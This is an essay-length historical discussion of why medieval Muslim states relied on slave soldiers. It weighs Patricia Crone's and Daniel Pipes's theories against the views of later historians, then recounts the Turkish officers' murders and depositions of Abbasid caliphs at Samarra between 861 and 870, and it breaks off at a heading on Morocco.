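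Hess, who thought Islamic political failure was a legend, called Crone's book the most powerful statement of the Abbasids' failure. But like Hess, Crone describes a society that stayed remarkably stable while slave soldiers and tribal conquerors came and went as its rulers. Landowners, merchants and religious scholars (the ulama) merged into a class of local notables who ran their towns and left the government to outsiders. The ulama even became more comfortable with their rulers, because a sultan who claimed no holiness was no longer a rival. Hess counts the survival of that society as success, while Crone asks why it could not produce its own rulers, which is the more useful question for explaining why the rulers were slaves.

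### What Pipes accepted and what he did not

Pipes (1986), whose own study had appeared a year after Crone's, gave *Slaves on Horses* a mixed review. He admired her account of the two centuries before al-Mu'tasim and agreed with her central point that military slavery resulted from political weakness, a view he said almost no other historians shared. Crone attributed the weakness to the rulers' lack of legitimacy, while Pipes attributed it to the permanent gap between what Islam required of governments and what they did.

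Crone does not think the quality of the soldiers explains military slavery. If it did, she argues, Christian states would have copied the practice, since they could get slaves and knew what mamluks could do. Some Christians did admire the system. Benedikt Kuripešič, a sixteenth-century Austrian official, wanted to imitate the Ottoman army because its soldiers were not privileged nobles, but he was not interested in the fact that they were slaves.

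Pipes was much less satisfied with Crone's explanation of slavery itself. He pointed out that many rulers outside Islam have lacked legitimacy, yet none developed a comparable system. A caliph who distrusted his subjects had reason to look for outsiders, but that doesn't explain why the outsiders had to be slaves. Pipes complained that Crone brushed the matter aside by calling the reliance on freedmen "not particularly remarkable". This is unfair, because she was writing about freedmen in the early Abbasid household and government, and she went on to say how remarkable it was that such men controlled the state within a century.

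Crone attempts an answer in her notes. Other rulers whose authority meant little to their subjects also turned to unlikely guards. The Mauryan emperors of ancient India bought Greek women to protect the palace, and a Hunnish ruler in fourth-century China had a guard of ten thousand female archers. The kings of Dahomey in West Africa had regiments of women. The Wolof kings of Senegal, who preyed on their own subjects to supply European slave traders, relied almost entirely on slaves. Crone suggests that Muslims chose slaves over women because Arabs had sometimes taken armed slaves to war before Islam, whereas armed women would have seemed even stranger to them.

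These parallels make it plausible that insecure rulers like guards with no place in politics. They do not show that a lack of legitimacy leads to slave armies, because Crone chose cases that fit and did not look for insecure rulers who did something else. Her own notes mention one such ruler, Ivan the Terrible. She saw his oprichnina, the private corps he turned on the Russian nobility, as a response to a similar problem, but it had no slaves. Pipes was right that a lack of legitimacy does not explain the slavery by itself.

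His claim that Crone could not explain why the practice spread is weaker. She says little more than that it "soon spread" once the caliphs had endorsed it, but she also dates slave armies in Tunisia and Spain to the years between 800 and 820, and another in Egypt to about the same time. Their masters cannot have been copying al-Mu'tasim, who became caliph in 833. If Islamic law made every Muslim government suspect, we would expect rulers with little in common to arrive at the same remedy independently. Later, as the empire broke up, many of the men who founded new states were themselves slave soldiers or foreign mercenaries, and they recreated the system they knew.

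This reply works less well for later centuries. Crone says that rulers could eventually earn some respect by protecting Islamic law and fighting unbelievers. The Ottomans were very successful at this because they rose to power as leaders of holy war. Yet they built the greatest slave corps of all, and filled it by enslaving their own Christian peasants, which Islamic law forbade. If a lack of legitimacy had been the main reason for using slave soldiers, the Ottomans should have needed them less than the Abbasids did.

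Crone and Pipes disagree most sharply over geography. Crone claims that slave soldiers were everywhere in the Muslim Middle East but wholly absent from Muslim countries where conquest had not destroyed the older culture. Kings there, she says, could still draw on pre-Islamic traditions of rule. Her example is Java, whose Muslim kings had aristocracies. Pipes called this "nonsense" and replied that military slavery had flourished in every part of the Muslim world, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, Anatolia and India.

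Crone could answer Pipes on West Africa and Anatolia, but India is harder to reconcile with her theory. She knew that West African rulers used slave soldiers, but she linked them to the slave trade and did not consider them an Islamic institution. On Anatolia, Pipes assumed that she meant only the lands the Arabs had conquered, though her wording could also cover the Turkish conquest of Byzantine territory. In India, Hindu culture survived the Muslim conquest, yet the sultans of Delhi used slave soldiers throughout. They had presumably brought the practice from Afghanistan and Iran. That explanation is sensible, but it differs from Crone's because it treats military slavery as a custom that conquerors carried into countries where, under her theory, they should not have needed it.

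### Were the first Turks really slaves?

Crone and Pipes both assume that al-Mu'tasim's Turks were mostly slaves. Other historians are less sure, and there is similar doubt about soldiers who served before the Samarra period. According to *Turks in Early Muslim Service*, an Umayyad governor defeated the city of Bukhara and its Turkish allies in 674, then took two or four thousand captives to Basra as slaves. There they formed a unit of archers famous for their skill, but it is unclear whether they were still slaves while they served.

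Part of the difficulty is that the words used for these soldiers did not always mean "slave". Writers often called them *ghilman*, the plural of a word that can mean a boy, a servant or a slave. They also used *mawla*, which can mean a freed slave or a free man who had converted to Islam under someone's patronage. Prince al-Afshin was al-Mu'tasim's *mawla* in the second sense. M. A. Shaban thought "slave" was an empty title for such powerful men, and he emphasized the princes in al-Mu'tasim's service. Crone agreed that the princes mattered, but thought it far-fetched to deny on their account that there were slaves too.

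The French historian Étienne de la Vaissière makes a more careful case. He accepts that the Turks of Samarra had been enslaved, but argues that most were grown men, captured in war and wanted for the skills they already had, and that slavery was a brief stage through which they entered the Muslim world. In his view, historians have projected the later Egyptian system, with its young boys and years of schooling, back onto ninth-century Iraq. The American historian Matthew Gordon, who has written a book on the Samarra Turks, disagrees. He grants that Bugha was captured with his sons and so must have been an adult, but he does not find enough evidence that the rest were like him. He also doubts that enslavement stopped mattering to a man once he was free.

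The evidence for slavery is good but limited. Al-Ya'qubi got part of his description of the yearly purchases at Samarqand from the man who made them. Dionysius of Tell-Mahre, a Christian writing in Syriac at the time, described al-Mu'tasim's campaign against the Byzantine city of Amorium in 838 and called the caliph's Turkish and black troops slaves, never freedmen. He had no obvious reason to flatter or insult them, and he was not using the ambiguous Arabic terms, though he may not have known each man's legal position. The evidence for schooling is much weaker. No surviving source explains how the Turks of Samarra learned to use their weapons, and men from the steppe may have needed little teaching.

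Early manumission would not much weaken either Crone's theory or Pipes's. Crone thinks al-Mu'tasim usually freed his Turks, and Pipes's definition requires only slave origin. The Turks' age at capture matters more, because a veteran archer whom the caliph bought and soon freed did not owe his training to him.

A foreigner recruited as an adult would still fit most of Crone's argument. He would be as ignorant of Baghdad's quarrels as any boy, and as useful to a caliph whom the ulama opposed. But he would be less dependent, because he had grown up with his own family and people and remembered them. The institution would also have begun later. If rulers began systematically raising slave boys only after al-Mu'tasim, then the ruin of the Abna' explains why a caliph turned to foreigners, but historians must look to a later period to explain why rulers started to buy children and raise them as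 soldiers.

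## Did rulers buy soldiers because their subjects would not serve? Daniel Pipes's answer

The ruin of Baghdad's old nobility cannot explain why rulers in Bengal or West Africa also bought soldiers. Pipes looked for a cause that Muslim states shared for a thousand years, and he suggested that their subjects did not want to fight for them. In his account, Islam had taught people to expect a united community under a rightful leader. No actual government came close to this ideal, so most Muslims left politics and war to others. Rulers had to find soldiers elsewhere, and he argued that enslaving boys was the best way to get and keep them.

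In the third chapter of *Slave Soldiers and Islam*, Pipes asks why anyone would recruit soldiers by enslaving them, and why only Muslims did so regularly. He wants one answer to both questions. The advantages of slave soldiers would not be enough to answer the second, because Christian, Hindu and Chinese rulers could have had the same advantages.

### The explanations Pipes rejects

Pipes quickly dismisses climate as an explanation. Most Muslim lands from Spain to northern India had the same hot, dry climate before Islam, when nobody there had slave armies. Military slavery also took hold in the wetter south and east of India.

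The Turks are a more plausible cause, since they served in almost every slave corps in the Middle East and northern India. But Byzantium, China and pre-Islamic Iran had dealt with Turks without enslaving them as soldiers, and Turks fought for Muslims for about 150 years before becoming military slaves. There were also no Turks in Spain when its Umayyad ruler al-Hakam I (796–822) built a force of 5,000 mamluks, whom he called "the Mutes" because they did not speak Arabic. Africans also served as slave soldiers in large numbers. Bacharach (2009) observed in *African Military Slaves in the Medieval Middle East* that scholars had concentrated on Turkish cavalry, and wrote instead about African slave soldiers in Iraq and Egypt.

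Pipes takes the stirrup more seriously. The historian Lynn White had argued that it changed European society by letting a rider put his horse's whole weight behind a lance. Equipping one such horseman cost about as much as plough-teams for ten families, and the men who received land to pay for it became an aristocracy. Pipes adapts this idea to the Muslim world. Most regions with dense populations could not raise warhorses, so the stirrup would have shifted power to the peoples of the steppe and desert, and military slavery would have been a way to acquire the riders as well as the horses. Pipes says he offers this argument "without being convinced of it myself". China and Hindu India had the same problem but did not buy slave armies, and many slave soldiers, including the Ottoman Janissaries, fought on foot.

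The last rival explanation is that Muslim rulers ran their states like large households and wanted dependants to carry out their will. Pipes replies that this only raises the question of why they ruled that way, and that several leading dynasties also had important feudal features. He adds that rulers bought these slaves as soldiers first and used them as political agents second.

The last reply is doubtful for the earliest slave corps. The historian Xu Feifei, in *9 世纪阿拔斯王朝军事奴隶制的兴起及其原因新论* (a new account of why Abbasid military slavery arose), points out that al-Mu'tasim's Turks mainly guarded the caliph and followed him on only one campaign during his reign, against Amorium. The corps seems to have served at least as much to protect him from rivals at home as to fight wars.

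### From religious ideals to missing soldiers

That left Islam, which fitted the map much better than the other candidates. Pipes warns that a good fit proves little. Big fires attract many fire engines, but nobody would fight fires by sending fewer engines. To show that Islam led to military slavery, he needed a mechanism connecting the two. He presents the one he found as a hypothesis and "a springboard for discussion", and says he does not firmly believe it.

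The mechanism starts with the unusual importance of government in Islam. Judaism and Christianity took shape without the support of a state, so their followers could regard government as a necessary evil. Muhammad founded a state as well as a religion, and Islamic law needs a government to enforce it. The law's political ideals are that all Muslims should form one community, the *umma*, under one caliph, and that they should fight unbelievers and never one another.

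These hopes soon failed. Muslims were fighting a civil war by 657, and Spain broke away from the caliphs in 756. For about a century after that, another region became independent roughly every five years. By 929 three men claimed to be caliph at the same time. Muslims also fought one another far more often than they fought unbelievers, if only because Muslim neighbours were closer.

Pipes thinks Muslim rulers were no worse than others, but their subjects expected more of them. He compares these subjects to Americans who heard for twenty years after the Second World War how virtuous their country was and then felt betrayed by Vietnam and Watergate. He thinks Americans got over their disappointment, but premodern Muslims could not because their religion kept renewing the ideal.

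So they devoted themselves to their families, neighbourhoods, schools of religious law and, from the twelfth century, Sufi brotherhoods, where they could live as Islam required. None of these groups could tax people or raise an army. While Crone had started from rulers who could not justify their power, Pipes starts from subjects who no longer cared who ruled, as long as the ruler was a Muslim who upheld the law.

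### Recruits from the margins

If farmers and townsmen would not fight, rulers had to find soldiers elsewhere. Pipes argues that nearly all the soldiers came from "marginal areas", his term for the steppes, deserts, mountains and forests that settled governments did not control. No police or garrison protected people there, so every man learned to fight. Ibn Khaldun wrote that desert nomads always carried weapons and took only hurried naps, in company or in the saddle. Pipes adds that these people had never lived under a government, so they had not been disappointed by one.

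Pipes uses Egypt to show how much changed. Before Islam, native Egyptians usually fought in Egypt's armies, as the main force when the country was independent and as auxiliaries under foreign rule. After the Arab conquest they largely disappeared from the government's forces, and returned only when Muhammad Ali, the Ottoman governor, conscripted peasants in 1823.

Soldiers from the margins founded most Muslim dynasties, but they did not remain good soldiers for long. Pipes bases his account of their decline on Ibn Khaldun, who thought that a people conquered through group feeling (*'asabiyya*), the willingness of its men to fight for one another. After victory, he argued, the ruler's love of glory weakened this feeling, luxury ruined the economy, and the soldiers' sons grew up in comfort without learning to cross a desert or live by raiding. Ibn Khaldun wrote that the warriors eventually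 became no different from artisans, except that they were unable to work.

The ruler, meanwhile, fell out with the men who had put him in power. They thought he owed them his throne, and he wanted to rule without them. Eventually "his own people become, in fact, his enemies". He needed new friends, and Ibn Khaldun advised him to look for outsiders used to hunger and hardship, who might cure the dynasty of its "senility". But the cure did not last, because the new men also became overbearing.

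Pipes turns this into a general rule. Within two or three generations of a conquest, the soldiers' descendants had either lost their toughness or become unmanageable, and the ruler had to import replacements. The replacements declined too, so he had to keep importing more.

Pipes admits in a footnote that he is taking Ibn Khaldun out of context, because Ibn Khaldun wrote about groups and Pipes is interested in individuals. The difference matters because a boy taken from his tribe by a trader has lost the solidarity that Ibn Khaldun thought made tribesmen formidable. Ibn Khaldun's partial answer was that slaves and trained outsiders could come to share their patrons' group feeling as if it were their own.

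Pipes tests the rule on the first two Islamic centuries and finds that the caliphs needed new soldiers twice. By about 684, some fifty years after the conquests began, many Arab tribesmen had settled down or begun to feud with the government. Commanders recruited freed slaves and converts in their place, each of whom depended on an Arab patron. The caliphs needed new soldiers again when the Abna', the heirs of the Abbasid revolution, did badly in the civil war that began in 811.

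The timing fits Pipes's explanation well, but there are only two cases, and most of the first replacements were Muslims from the empire's own population, who should have refused to serve if he is right. Pipes answers that Muslims then made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the population in the main provinces, too few to leave power to anyone else, and that they were still fighting mostly unbelievers.

### Slaves, mercenaries and allies

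A ruler who needed outsiders could enslave them, hire them, or ally with their chiefs. Pipes compares the three methods in detail.

| | Military slaves | Mercenaries | Allied tribesmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting them | The ruler could buy or capture them or take them as tribute, even from hostile peoples | They had to want the job, and came only from friendly peoples | They came when an alliance suited them |
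| Choosing them | One boy at a time | A company at a time | A tribe at a time |
| Training them | Boys learned new methods and obedience for years | Grown men arrived ready to fight and disliked new methods | Tribesmen fought in their own way and were not used to a chain of command |
| Controlling them | They had no relatives nearby and no other income, and served all year | They could desert, mutiny or plunder their employer | They kept their own loyalties, and had families and herds to go home to |
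| Main drawbacks | Price, distance and long preparation | Unreliable loyalty | A threat to the ruler's independence |

Weak dynasties had the most trouble paying for slave soldiers. Their rulers could not capture boys in war, as strong rulers could, so they had to buy them while their income was falling. The Mamluk sultanate's constant purchases added significantly to its economic troubles.

Because the slaves came from far away, other people had power over the supply. The Abbasids relied on the Tahirids, the governors of eastern Iran, to send them slave boys, which made the Tahirids stronger. After the Ottomans and the Mamluk sultanate became enemies, the Ottomans could have stopped recruits from the Black Sea and the Caucasus from reaching the sultanate. Pipes reports that historians still do not know why the Ottomans let the trade continue.

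The third drawback was delay. Mercenaries could fight at once, but a twelve-year-old slave would not be ready for a war that began the following spring. Pipes says that price and distance became serious problems only when a dynasty was in decline, which the ruler who founded the corps would not have foreseen. That helps to explain the founder's choice, but it left his descendants with these problems when they were least able to handle them.

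Pipes supports most of the comparison with general reasoning and scattered examples. He does not count how often slaves, mercenaries and allies rebelled, so he shows why a ruler might have expected slaves to be more loyal but not that they were. He also compares a well-run slave corps with mercenaries and allies at their worst. His claim that slave agents were completely devoted to the ruler and lacked "any trace of envy" is hard to reconcile with his own count of some fifty slaves who became rulers themselves.

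### Would a deposed ruler have been comforted?

Pipes explains those fifty by distinguishing the state from the people who run it. Mercenaries who felt cheated might plunder the country or go home. Slave soldiers had grown up inside the government and belonged to its elite. When they revolted, he argues, they attacked "the individuals in charge" and never the state, so if they won, they took over a working government.

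Officials and judges might have found this reassuring, because they could hope to keep their posts. Taxpayers had less reason to, since Pipes concedes that slave soldiers continued to prey on the population. A deposed ruler would not have been reassured, because he was the individual in charge and had bought the slaves to protect him. Mercenaries who robbed a province and then went home would have left him in power.

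Pipes's own account suggests that slave soldiers were both loyal and dangerous because they had nowhere else to go. Their master trusted them for that reason, but it also meant they had to settle their grievances where they were, which for a palace guard was inside the palace. Pipes even calls the slave king "the logical culmination of military slavery", though not its purpose.

The claim that slaves never attacked the state also needs an exception, because those who broke away took territory from it. Pipes writes that slaves were too deeply involved in the government to set up one of their own. But besides Sebuktigin, the founder of the Ghaznavid dynasty, his summary for the Middle East Forum includes a slave soldier who broke away from his masters, the Ghurids of Afghanistan, and founded the first dynasty of the Delhi sultanate.

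### Did Muslims really refuse to fight?

The weakest part of Pipes's argument is his claim that ordinary Muslims withdrew from public life. Much of his evidence comes from unusually pious people. Some Sufis would not touch an emir's money. In the thirteenth century, jurists in Egypt forbade prayer in a chapel that the sultan had built by inhumane methods. Some believers reportedly refused to drink from a government canal or to tie their bootlaces by the light of a government lamp. These stories show that some Muslims thought power was unclean, but people with such strict scruples are unlikely to have been typical, and the stories do not explain why a farmer stayed out of the army.

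Pipes's best example comes from 999, when the Samanid dynasty was collapsing in Central Asia and the people asked their religious teachers whether to fight. The teachers answered that when a war was only about worldly goods, Muslims did not have to "lay themselves out to be murdered". The invaders were Muslims too. Ordinary people had been readier to fight under the early Samanids, when Muslims were still a minority in most places. Pipes's argument would predict this contrast.

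Pipes admits that Muslims fought when unbelievers threatened them. Townsmen in Syria took up arms when the Byzantines were a danger, between about 950 and 1150, and the Sarbadars, a movement in Iran, fought the Mongols. He also names Spain, India, and Anatolia and the Balkans as frontiers where subjects responded well to their rulers' need for troops.

This exception is a serious problem for his theory. If rulers bought slaves because their subjects would not serve, frontier states with willing subjects should have needed fewer slaves. Yet slave soldiers were prominent in Muslim Spain, the Delhi sultanate and the Ottoman Empire. Pipes could reply that these rulers also fought Muslims and had rivals at home. But a sultan who wanted slaves to protect him from rivals was using them as political agents, which Pipes treats as a secondary reason for buying them.

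It is also unclear whether subjects refused to serve or rulers refused to enlist them. Pipes insists that if ordinary Muslims had wanted to take part, "no one could have prevented them". That is too confident, because a ruler with professional cavalry could keep farmers out of his army, and he had good reason to avoid arming the people he taxed. Muhammad Ali later conscripted Egyptian peasants because, Pipes explains, his Nubian recruits were dying and he had seen how well a national army served the French. The peasants did not have to regain their faith in government first. Perhaps earlier rulers could have conscripted them too but preferred not to.

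Rulers may have bought soldiers from the steppe because they fought better than the rulers' own subjects. If a Turkish archer was worth several farmers in battle, a ruler would have wanted him even if the farmers were eager to serve. Pipes's strongest reply is that Byzantium and China faced the same horsemen but relied less on outsiders. Even if his explanation is wrong, the greater reliance of Muslim states on outsiders still needs explaining.

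### Hiring Muslims and buying Christians

The Mughal emperors of India are the main exception among the great Muslim dynasties. They used Hindus as palace guards and lower-class men as infantry, and attracted cavalry from Iran and Central Asia with especially high pay. Pipes says they often had trouble finding these troops and keeping them loyal, which supports his view that slaves were easier to control. But the Mughals also show that a rich Muslim ruler could find outsiders without enslaving them. They are only a partial exception, because many of the emperors' officers recruited slave soldiers extensively.

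The British West India Regiments, slave units that served in the Caribbean, are the best test from outside the Muslim world. The planters refused to sell their slaves, so the army bought men from Africa, looking for warlike peoples and setting a minimum height. At first it expected the soldiers to remain celibate, and it kept them away from plantation slaves. In 1807 it freed about 10,000 of them at once. Apart from a revolt on Dominica in 1802, the regiments proved loyal and effective, even against other Africans who had rebelled or run away.

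The British had therefore arrived at much of the system that Pipes describes, although disappointment with the ideal of the *umma* played no part. Tropical disease had left them short of usable soldiers, and they found that carefully chosen, isolated slaves could serve instead. This supports Pipes's account of why slave soldiers were useful, but it also shows that something other than Islam could create the need for them.

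Pipes gives four reasons for not counting the regiments as a true parallel. The army created them in an emergency, kept them far from the capital, wanted them for one task, and put them under white officers who despised them. The army kept a West India Regiment until 1927, although Pipes says the regiments disappeared after 1815. It stopped buying men when Britain abolished the slave trade. The racism may be the most revealing difference. White observers found it revolting to see black troops guarding white deserters, so it is hard to imagine such troops protecting the king. Muslim rulers faced no comparable outcry when they promoted slaves.

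Other parallels are less exact. One historian estimates that slaves made up three-quarters of the Muscovite cavalry in the 1550s, but individual nobles brought them to war. The West African kingdom of Oyo kept slave cavalry on duty all year, a practice it may have copied from Muslim neighbours. Pipes has since added cases he had missed, including the army of Leopold II of Belgium in the Congo. *Arming Slaves*, a 2006 book of essays, includes *The Mamlūk Institution, or One Thousand Years of Military Slavery* and a chapter on "military slavery" among the Chikunda of southern Africa. Amitai takes the book as evidence that people have armed slaves for thousands of years on nearly every continent, though nowhere on the Muslim scale. Pipes's "only Muslims" should probably be "Muslims far more than anyone else".

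### Does Pipes explain too much by religion?

Pipes concludes that military slavery had "almost nothing to do with material circumstances". He expected readers to object, and replied that modern people see religion in a Protestant way, as private belief, whereas premodern Jews and Muslims lived under a religious law that covered nearly everything. This is a fair warning against dismissing his theory too quickly, but it explains why readers might be sceptical without showing that they are wrong. Even if religious law governed a farmer's meals and prayers, something else may have kept him out of the army.

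Pipes mentions two other possible reasons for Muslims' indifference to their rulers. In the dry, trade-dependent Middle East, people may have formed weak ties to territory. And long before Islam, the region's cities were used to paying foreign empires to let them run their own affairs. He puts both ideas in a footnote, although either would make Islam much less important to his explanation.

Pipes also lists conditions that made military slavery easier, and some of them connect it to Islam without relying on disappointed ideals. The ruler received a fifth of all war booty, including captives, so one who was successful in war could own thousands of slaves. Inheritance law divided large fortunes among many heirs, which left few great families strong enough to keep slaves out of high office. Muslims also readily accepted converts, and a freed slave stayed attached to his former master. Pipes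 treats these conditions as background, but they explain better than the theory of withdrawal why the outsiders were slaves.

Scholars received the book as important research. In the reviews that Pipes quotes on his website, Donald Little calls it the fullest discussion of the subject so far and its arguments "stimulating, even provocative", and Fedwa Malti-Douglas expects it to encourage "further debate". Even in these quotations, which are there to advertise the book, no reviewer says that Pipes has found the cause. A popular notice in Wilson Quarterly's *Current Books* was less careful, reporting that 80 per cent of Muslim dynasties "relied heavily" on slave soldiers, whereas Pipes had estimated that "perhaps four-fifths" made regular use of them.

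Xu, writing more recently, groups Pipes with Crone and considers their explanation deeper than its rivals, but too simple and absolute about the hostility between rulers and believers. Xu also notes that slave regiments were the core of Muslim armies but that free soldiers always outnumbered them. This does not refute Pipes, since many of the free soldiers were outsiders too. But al-Ma'mun's main force came from the nobles of Khurasan and Central Asia, and Khurasan had been part of the empire for well over a century. He had just won a civil war with his subjects' help, so it is hard to say that they would not serve.

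Xu proposes that the caliph had trouble controlling free Muslims. They might fight for him, but he could not command them as he could a slave or a freedman. This idea is close to the household theory that Pipes rejected, and by itself it does not explain why rulers elsewhere, who also wanted obedient soldiers, did not buy them. Xu answers that Muslim society had plenty of slaves, did not clearly forbid them to fight and did not think it shameful to promote them, whereas Rome, which also had plenty, barred them from the army. This account fits the frontier states better, because an Ottoman sultan whose subjects were eager for holy war could still want guards who belonged to him.

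## What happened when slave soldiers took power?

Owning his guards did not help a ruler who could no longer make them obey. Al-Mu'tasim had built Samarra to house his Turks, and between 861 and 870 five caliphs from his family reigned there in quick succession. Turkish officers had a part in nearly all of their deaths. The Turks controlled the palace and repeatedly deposed caliphs, but they never tried to abolish the dynasty.

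| Caliph | Reign | Father | How the reign ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| al-Mutawakkil | 847–861 | al-Mu'tasim | Turkish officers killed him, probably with his heir's help |
| al-Muntasir | 861–862 | al-Mutawakkil | He died after six months, of illness or poison |
| al-Musta'in | 862–866 | A son of al-Mu'tasim | He lost a civil war, and his successor had him killed |
| al-Mu'tazz | 866–869 | al-Mutawakkil | Unpaid troops deposed him, and he died in their hands |
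| al-Muhtadi | 869–870 | A son of al-Mu'tasim | Turkish troops defeated and killed him |
| al-Mu'tamid | 870–892 | al-Mutawakkil | He died a natural death |

### The murder of al-Mutawakkil

The main source is *Incipient Decline*, one of the later volumes of al-Tabari's *History*. Al-Tabari was about twenty-two when the caliph died, and he collected the stories of people who had been in the palace that night, including a court singer and a black slave named 'Ath'ath.

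Al-Mutawakkil had acted against the Turks long before they turned on him. Around 849 he ordered the killing of Aytakh, one of the commanders whom al-Mu'tasim had called useless. He had it done in Baghdad because Aytakh's men would have protected him in Samarra. Later he moved his court to Damascus, perhaps to escape the Turks, but the climate was bad and the troops mutinied over pay. In October 861 he ordered his officials to confiscate the estates of Wasif, another of al-Mu'tasim's old commanders. He meant to give them to his closest companion, al-Fath ibn Khaqan, but Wasif found out.

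The caliph was also humiliating his heir, al-Muntasir. At the end of Ramadan he told al-Muntasir to lead the public prayer, then gave the honour to a younger son, al-Mu'tazz. A few days later, at a drinking party, the caliph made al-Fath hit al-Muntasir on the back of the neck and announced that the prince was no longer heir. Al-Muntasir answered that beheading would have been easier to bear. According to one of al-Tabari's unnamed informants, the caliph planned to have him murdered two days later, together with Wasif and other Turkish officers. That may be true, but the caliph's killers would also have wanted people to believe it.

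That night an officer on duty in the palace, Bugha the Younger, sent the guests away, saying that the caliph had drunk fourteen measures and that nobody was supposed to stay once he had drunk seven. He locked every door except the one to the river, and the killers came in that way. They backed off when the caliph noticed them, until Bugha told them that they were as good as dead already, "so at least die with honor". Wasif had sent five of his sons to help. The killers cut al-Mutawakkil to pieces and killed al-Fath, who had tried to shield him. Al-Fath was the son of a Turk who had come to serve the caliphs.

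A Turkish woman had sent a note warning of the plot. Two officials, one of them al-Fath, discussed it and decided not to spoil their master's good mood by telling him, since they thought nobody would dare to carry it out. Al-Muntasir became caliph and told people that al-Fath had murdered his father and that he had killed al-Fath in return.

The swordsmen were Turks, but they could hardly have acted so confidently without a prince to put on the throne. Wasif stood to lose his land and al-Muntasir his inheritance, and the soldiers were not complaining about their wages that night.

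### Choosing a caliph

After the murder, any of al-Mutawakkil's other sons might want revenge, so the officers made al-Muntasir strike two of his brothers from the succession. When al-Muntasir died in June 862, three commanders made the other officers swear to accept whomever they chose. Al-Tabari, in *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate*, reports that the commanders ruled out all of al-Mutawakkil's sons but would not look outside "the offspring of our patron Mu'tasim". They still felt that they owed something to the family of the man who had bought them, even after killing his son.

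They chose al-Musta'in, a grandson of al-Mu'tasim. According to another early account, which the translator prints in a note, the oldest of the three commanders, Bugha the Elder, objected. He wanted a caliph whom the officers would fear, because under a weak one they would compete and kill one another. His colleagues persuaded him to agree. He died that summer. Within a year other Turks had murdered one of those colleagues, Utamish, who had made himself chief minister.

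The next quarrel began over rents from estates near Kufa, which Baghir, one of al-Mutawakkil's murderers, had received as a reward. A local man attacked one of Baghir's agents there and then took refuge with the secretary of Bugha the Younger. Baghir demanded the secretary's life and, when Bugha put him off, decided to kill Bugha, Wasif and the caliph together. He called in the men who had sworn to kill al-Mutawakkil and complained that Bugha and Wasif had "taken everything tangible and left us with nothing". A woman Baghir had divorced revealed the plot.

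Al-Musta'in assumed that Wasif and Bugha were also part of Baghir's plot, so he summoned them and reminded them that he had never asked them to make him caliph. The two men had Baghir hacked to death with axes. Baghir's comrades rioted, and early in 865 the caliph and his two patrons escaped down the Tigris to Baghdad.

Some Turkish officers followed al-Musta'in to Baghdad with their belts around their necks as a sign of submission. He reminded them that he had put some 2,000 of their sons on the army's payroll, provided for about 4,000 of their daughters, and given up his own gold and silver to please them. Then he forgave them. One officer replied that he should ride back to Samarra with them, then. The governor of Baghdad took offence at the officer's manners, al-Musta'in laughed at them, and the officers returned to Samarra furious. They took al-Mu'tazz out of prison and proclaimed him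 caliph, although they had earlier excluded him from the succession for fear of revenge.

A civil war followed, with al-Musta'in's supporters defending Baghdad and most of the Turks attacking it. In January 866 al-Musta'in gave up the throne in return for a promise of safety. Caliphs were willing to kill their relatives without encouragement from their soldiers, and al-Mu'tazz had al-Musta'in killed in October. Al-Mu'tazz was playing chess when a messenger brought him the head, and he finished the game before he looked at it. In the same year he imprisoned his brother al-Mu'ayyad, who soon died, and showed the judges the unmarked body as proof that he had not been murdered.

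### The money runs out

Al-Mu'tazz had promised ten months' pay on his accession but could find only two. Al-Musta'in had left about 500,000 dinars in the treasury at Samarra, while his mother had almost a million in hers. The war then made the shortage worse. By al-Tabari's figures, the troops' pay for 866 came to 200 million dinars, or two years of taxes. This covered the Turks, the Magharibah or "westerners", and a force of mercenaries called the Shakiriyya. The total is hard to believe, but the government clearly owed far more than it could collect.

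These groups also disliked one another. In 866 the Magharibah drove the Turks out of the main palace, complaining that every day the Turks killed one caliph, deposed another and murdered a minister. The two sides agreed that wherever a man from one was on duty, a man from the other would stand beside him. The agreement soon broke down, and the Turks killed both leaders of the Magharibah.

In October 867 Turkish and other Central Asian troops demanded four months' back pay. Wasif, one of the two officers who had dominated the court since 861, told them to "take dust", because there was no money. The troops cut off his head and put it on a stick that bakers used for stirring their ovens. The caliph al-Mu'tazz, who had not forgiven his father's murderers, had the other officer, Bugha the Younger, executed soon afterwards, but he still had to pay both officers' men.

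Wasif's son Salih blamed the government secretaries for the empty treasury and tortured several of them to find out where the money was. They either had none or would not say where it was. The soldiers then went to al-Mu'tazz and offered to kill Salih if he would pay them. He asked his mother, Qabiha, for the money, and she said she had none.

So in July 869 the soldiers joined Salih instead. They dragged the twenty-four-year-old caliph, al-Mu'tazz, out of his rooms with his shirt torn and bloody and made him stand in the midday sun, where a witness saw him lifting one foot and then the other from the hot ground. They gave him no food or water for three days and then reportedly walled him up in a small vault. The translator, George Saliba, suspects that chroniclers invented some of these elaborate deaths.

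Volume 36 of *The History of Al Tabari* includes the abdication document of the caliph al-Mu'tazz, which has him declare that he felt unequal to his duties and was resigning of his own free will. A few weeks later his mother, Qabiha, frightened of Salih, led the Turks to a hidden store of money and jewels. Part of it might have saved her son, at least until the soldiers' pay was next due.

The next caliph, al-Muhtadi, was pious, lived simply and heard his subjects' complaints in person, and the townspeople liked him. That winter the ordinary soldiers mutinied against their commanders, who had grown powerful while the men waited for their pay. Al-Muhtadi might have used this division, but he had little time. Musa, the son of Bugha the Elder, brought an army back from Iran, and Salih was dead by the end of January 870. The caliph then put Musa's brother on trial for embezzlement, promised him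 a pardon and had him executed anyway. In June, Musa's forces defeated al-Muhtadi's supporters and killed the caliph after he refused to abdicate.

### How the dynasty recovered

The Turks chose another son of al-Mutawakkil, al-Mu'tamid, who reigned for more than twenty years. His brother Abu Ahmad, known as al-Muwaffaq, ran the government and the army. In one account of al-Mutawakkil's murder, Abu Ahmad threw himself in front of his father until the attackers drove him off with their swords. He now worked closely with Musa, whom 'Ath'ath had named as one of the killers. Musa remained the leading general until he died in 877.

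Historians can only guess why this arrangement lasted. David Waines, who translated al-Tabari's account of these years, suggests that the Turkish leaders finally felt secure. Most of the older commanders were also dead by then. The court and the army also had an urgent common enemy in the Zanj, slaves and their allies who had rebelled in southern Iraq in 869. Al-Muwaffaq did not defeat them until 883. This fits Crone's view that slave armies needed a forceful master and a war. Al-Muwaffaq provided both, though he was not the caliph. His brother al-Mu'tamid was, but he remained a figurehead, now for al-Muwaffaq instead of for a general.

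The family therefore survived its guards, but its empire suffered badly. While the army fought in the capital, governors and rebels seized distant provinces and kept the tax revenue, which made the army even harder to pay.

### Morocco after Mulay Isma'il

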